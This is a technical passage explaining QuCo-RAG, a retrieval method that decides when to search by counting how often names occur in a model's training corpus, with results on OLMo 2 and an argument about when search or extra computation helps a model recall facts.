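*QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counts names in the text on which a model trained instead of using the model's probabilities, because models make confident errors. In the paper's opening example, DRAGIN assigns low uncertainty to an invented film director and high uncertainty to "II", which the model only had to copy from the question. The experiments mainly used OLMo 2, an open model whose training corpus of about 4 trillion tokens is public.

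Before the language model answers a question, QuCo-RAG counts how often each name in the question appears in the corpus, and runs a search if the average is below 1,000. After the language model writes each sentence, a smaller model extracts claims of the form $(h, r, t)$, such as a person, the relation "mother" and another person. If $h$ and $t$ never appear within 1,000 tokens of each other in the corpus, QuCo-RAG searches for $h$ and $r$ and has the language model rewrite the sentence.

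One test question asks for the mother of the director of the film *Polish-Russian War*. Without help, the model named the wrong director. FLARE detected low probability in the sentence but searched for that wrong name. QuCo-RAG searched at once because the film is rarely mentioned, and the model then named the right director, Xawery Żuławski. The model next made up a name for his mother. That name never appears near his in the corpus, so QuCo-RAG searched again, which led to the right answer.

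The table gives exact-match accuracy in percent and searches per question for the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2.

| Method | HotpotQA | Searches | 2WikiMultihopQA | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 24.4 | 0 | 28.5 | 0 |
| One search | 29.7 | 1.00 | 28.9 | 1.00 |
| FLARE | 15.3 | 1.69 | 26.2 | 0.93 |
| DRAGIN | 19.5 | 1.96 | 28.5 | 1.27 |
| ETC | 29.3 | 0.85 | 29.7 | 1.22 |
| QuCo-RAG | 35.0 | 1.70 | 41.7 | 2.50 |

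On HotpotQA, QuCo-RAG scored 19.7 points higher than FLARE with almost the same number of searches. On 2WikiMultihopQA, it searched more than twice as often as FLARE, so part of its gain there may come from the extra searches. The two systems also write different queries. An experiment with the 7-billion-parameter model avoids both problems. When QuCo-RAG used only its check on the question's names, it scored 27.6% on 2WikiMultihopQA with 0.76 searches per question, while searching for every question with the same query scored 23.7%. Name frequency therefore helped pick the questions where a search was worthwhile.

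Min and colleagues also grouped the 2WikiMultihopQA questions by how often the names in them appear in the corpus. Without search, the 7-billion-parameter model answered 12.8% correctly when the names never appeared and 25.9% when they appeared more than 5,000 times on average. FLARE searched 0.97 times per question in the first group and 1.37 times in the second, so its probability trigger fired less often on the questions where the model was less accurate without search. QuCo-RAG did not search more in total for rare names either, but it improved accuracy over no search by about 10 percentage points in the first group and 17 in the second.

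Corpus counts are also an imperfect guide to what a model knows. In a sample of wrong answers, the check on pairs of names caught only about half of the false sentences. In most of the sentences it missed, the two names appear together in the corpus, but in a different relation. The check can also flag a true sentence when the corpus uses another form of a name, and it doesn't detect faulty calculations. Counts from one model's corpus can still help another model. QuCo-RAG used OLMo's corpus in place of GPT-5-chat's undisclosed training data and raised the model's accuracy on 2WikiMultihopQA to 59.7%, compared with 51.0% for the best alternative.

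Another approach is to train the model to request searches itself. In *Retrieval as Generation* (2026), a model trained on examples with at most three searches usually made no more than two, even when allowed ten. On one dataset, though, it made more than three for 17% of questions.

### Missing facts and missing computation

A search adds information to the model's context, whereas a pause only gives the model more computation on information it already has. If nothing in the context or the model's training bears on a person's birthday, no number of pauses can make its expected loss on the date lower than it would be if it gave every date equal probability. If DIT trains on a text that contains the birthday, the model may learn the date from that text, as it could with ordinary fine-tuning.

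Experiments with looped models, which run the same layers several times, support this distinction. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) found that small models of the same size stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter whether they processed each token once or four times. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025), looped models with fewer parameters than an ordinary 1-billion-parameter model recalled facts less well than it did, but closed much more of the gap on reasoning tasks.

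Extra computation may still help a model recall a fact that it has stored but cannot readily produce. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) separates such facts from those a model never stored. Written reasoning recovered 40–65% of the stored facts but at most 20% of the others. According to *Thinking to Recall* (2026), part of the benefit of reasoning comes from the extra computation, regardless of what the reasoning tokens mean, as with a pause. The rest comes from writing down related facts, which can backfire if the model invents them. More reasoning does not always help. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) concludes that it is not yet effective for tasks that rely heavily on factual knowledge.

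The right remedy therefore depends on why a token is improbable:

| Reason | Would looking up a fact help? | Would extra computation help? |
|---|---|---|
| The model never learned the fact | Yes, if the search finds it | No |
| The model stored the fact but does not recall it | Yes, if the search finds it | Possibly |
| The model has not finished a calculation | Rarely | Possibly |
| The writer chose among equally good wordings | No | No |

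If "missing knowledge" in DIT's second premise means missing facts, a pause is the wrong remedy. The argument makes more sense if the phrase means calculations the model has not completed. These are also more relevant to GSM8K, where the question supplies nearly all the facts. But a pause can help with a calculation only if it is present while the model calculates, and a DIT model answers without pauses.
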